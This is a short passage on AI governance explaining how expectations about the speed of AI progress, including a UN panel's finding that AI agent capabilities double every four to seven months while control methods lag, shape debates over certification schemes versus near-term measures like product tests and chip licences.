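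Much of this dispute depends on how soon AI will transform economies and armies. People who expect enormous changes within a few years value even a short delay, while those who expect the changes to take decades foresee years of lost sales and growing competition. The UN's scientific panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling roughly every four to seven months, and reliable methods of controlling the agents were lagging. At that rate, a certification scheme that took three years to negotiate would have to cover agents whose capacity had grown between 35 and 500 times. That makes safety rules more urgent, but it also favours measures governments can use now, such as product tests and existing chip licences, over an international body they have yet to create.
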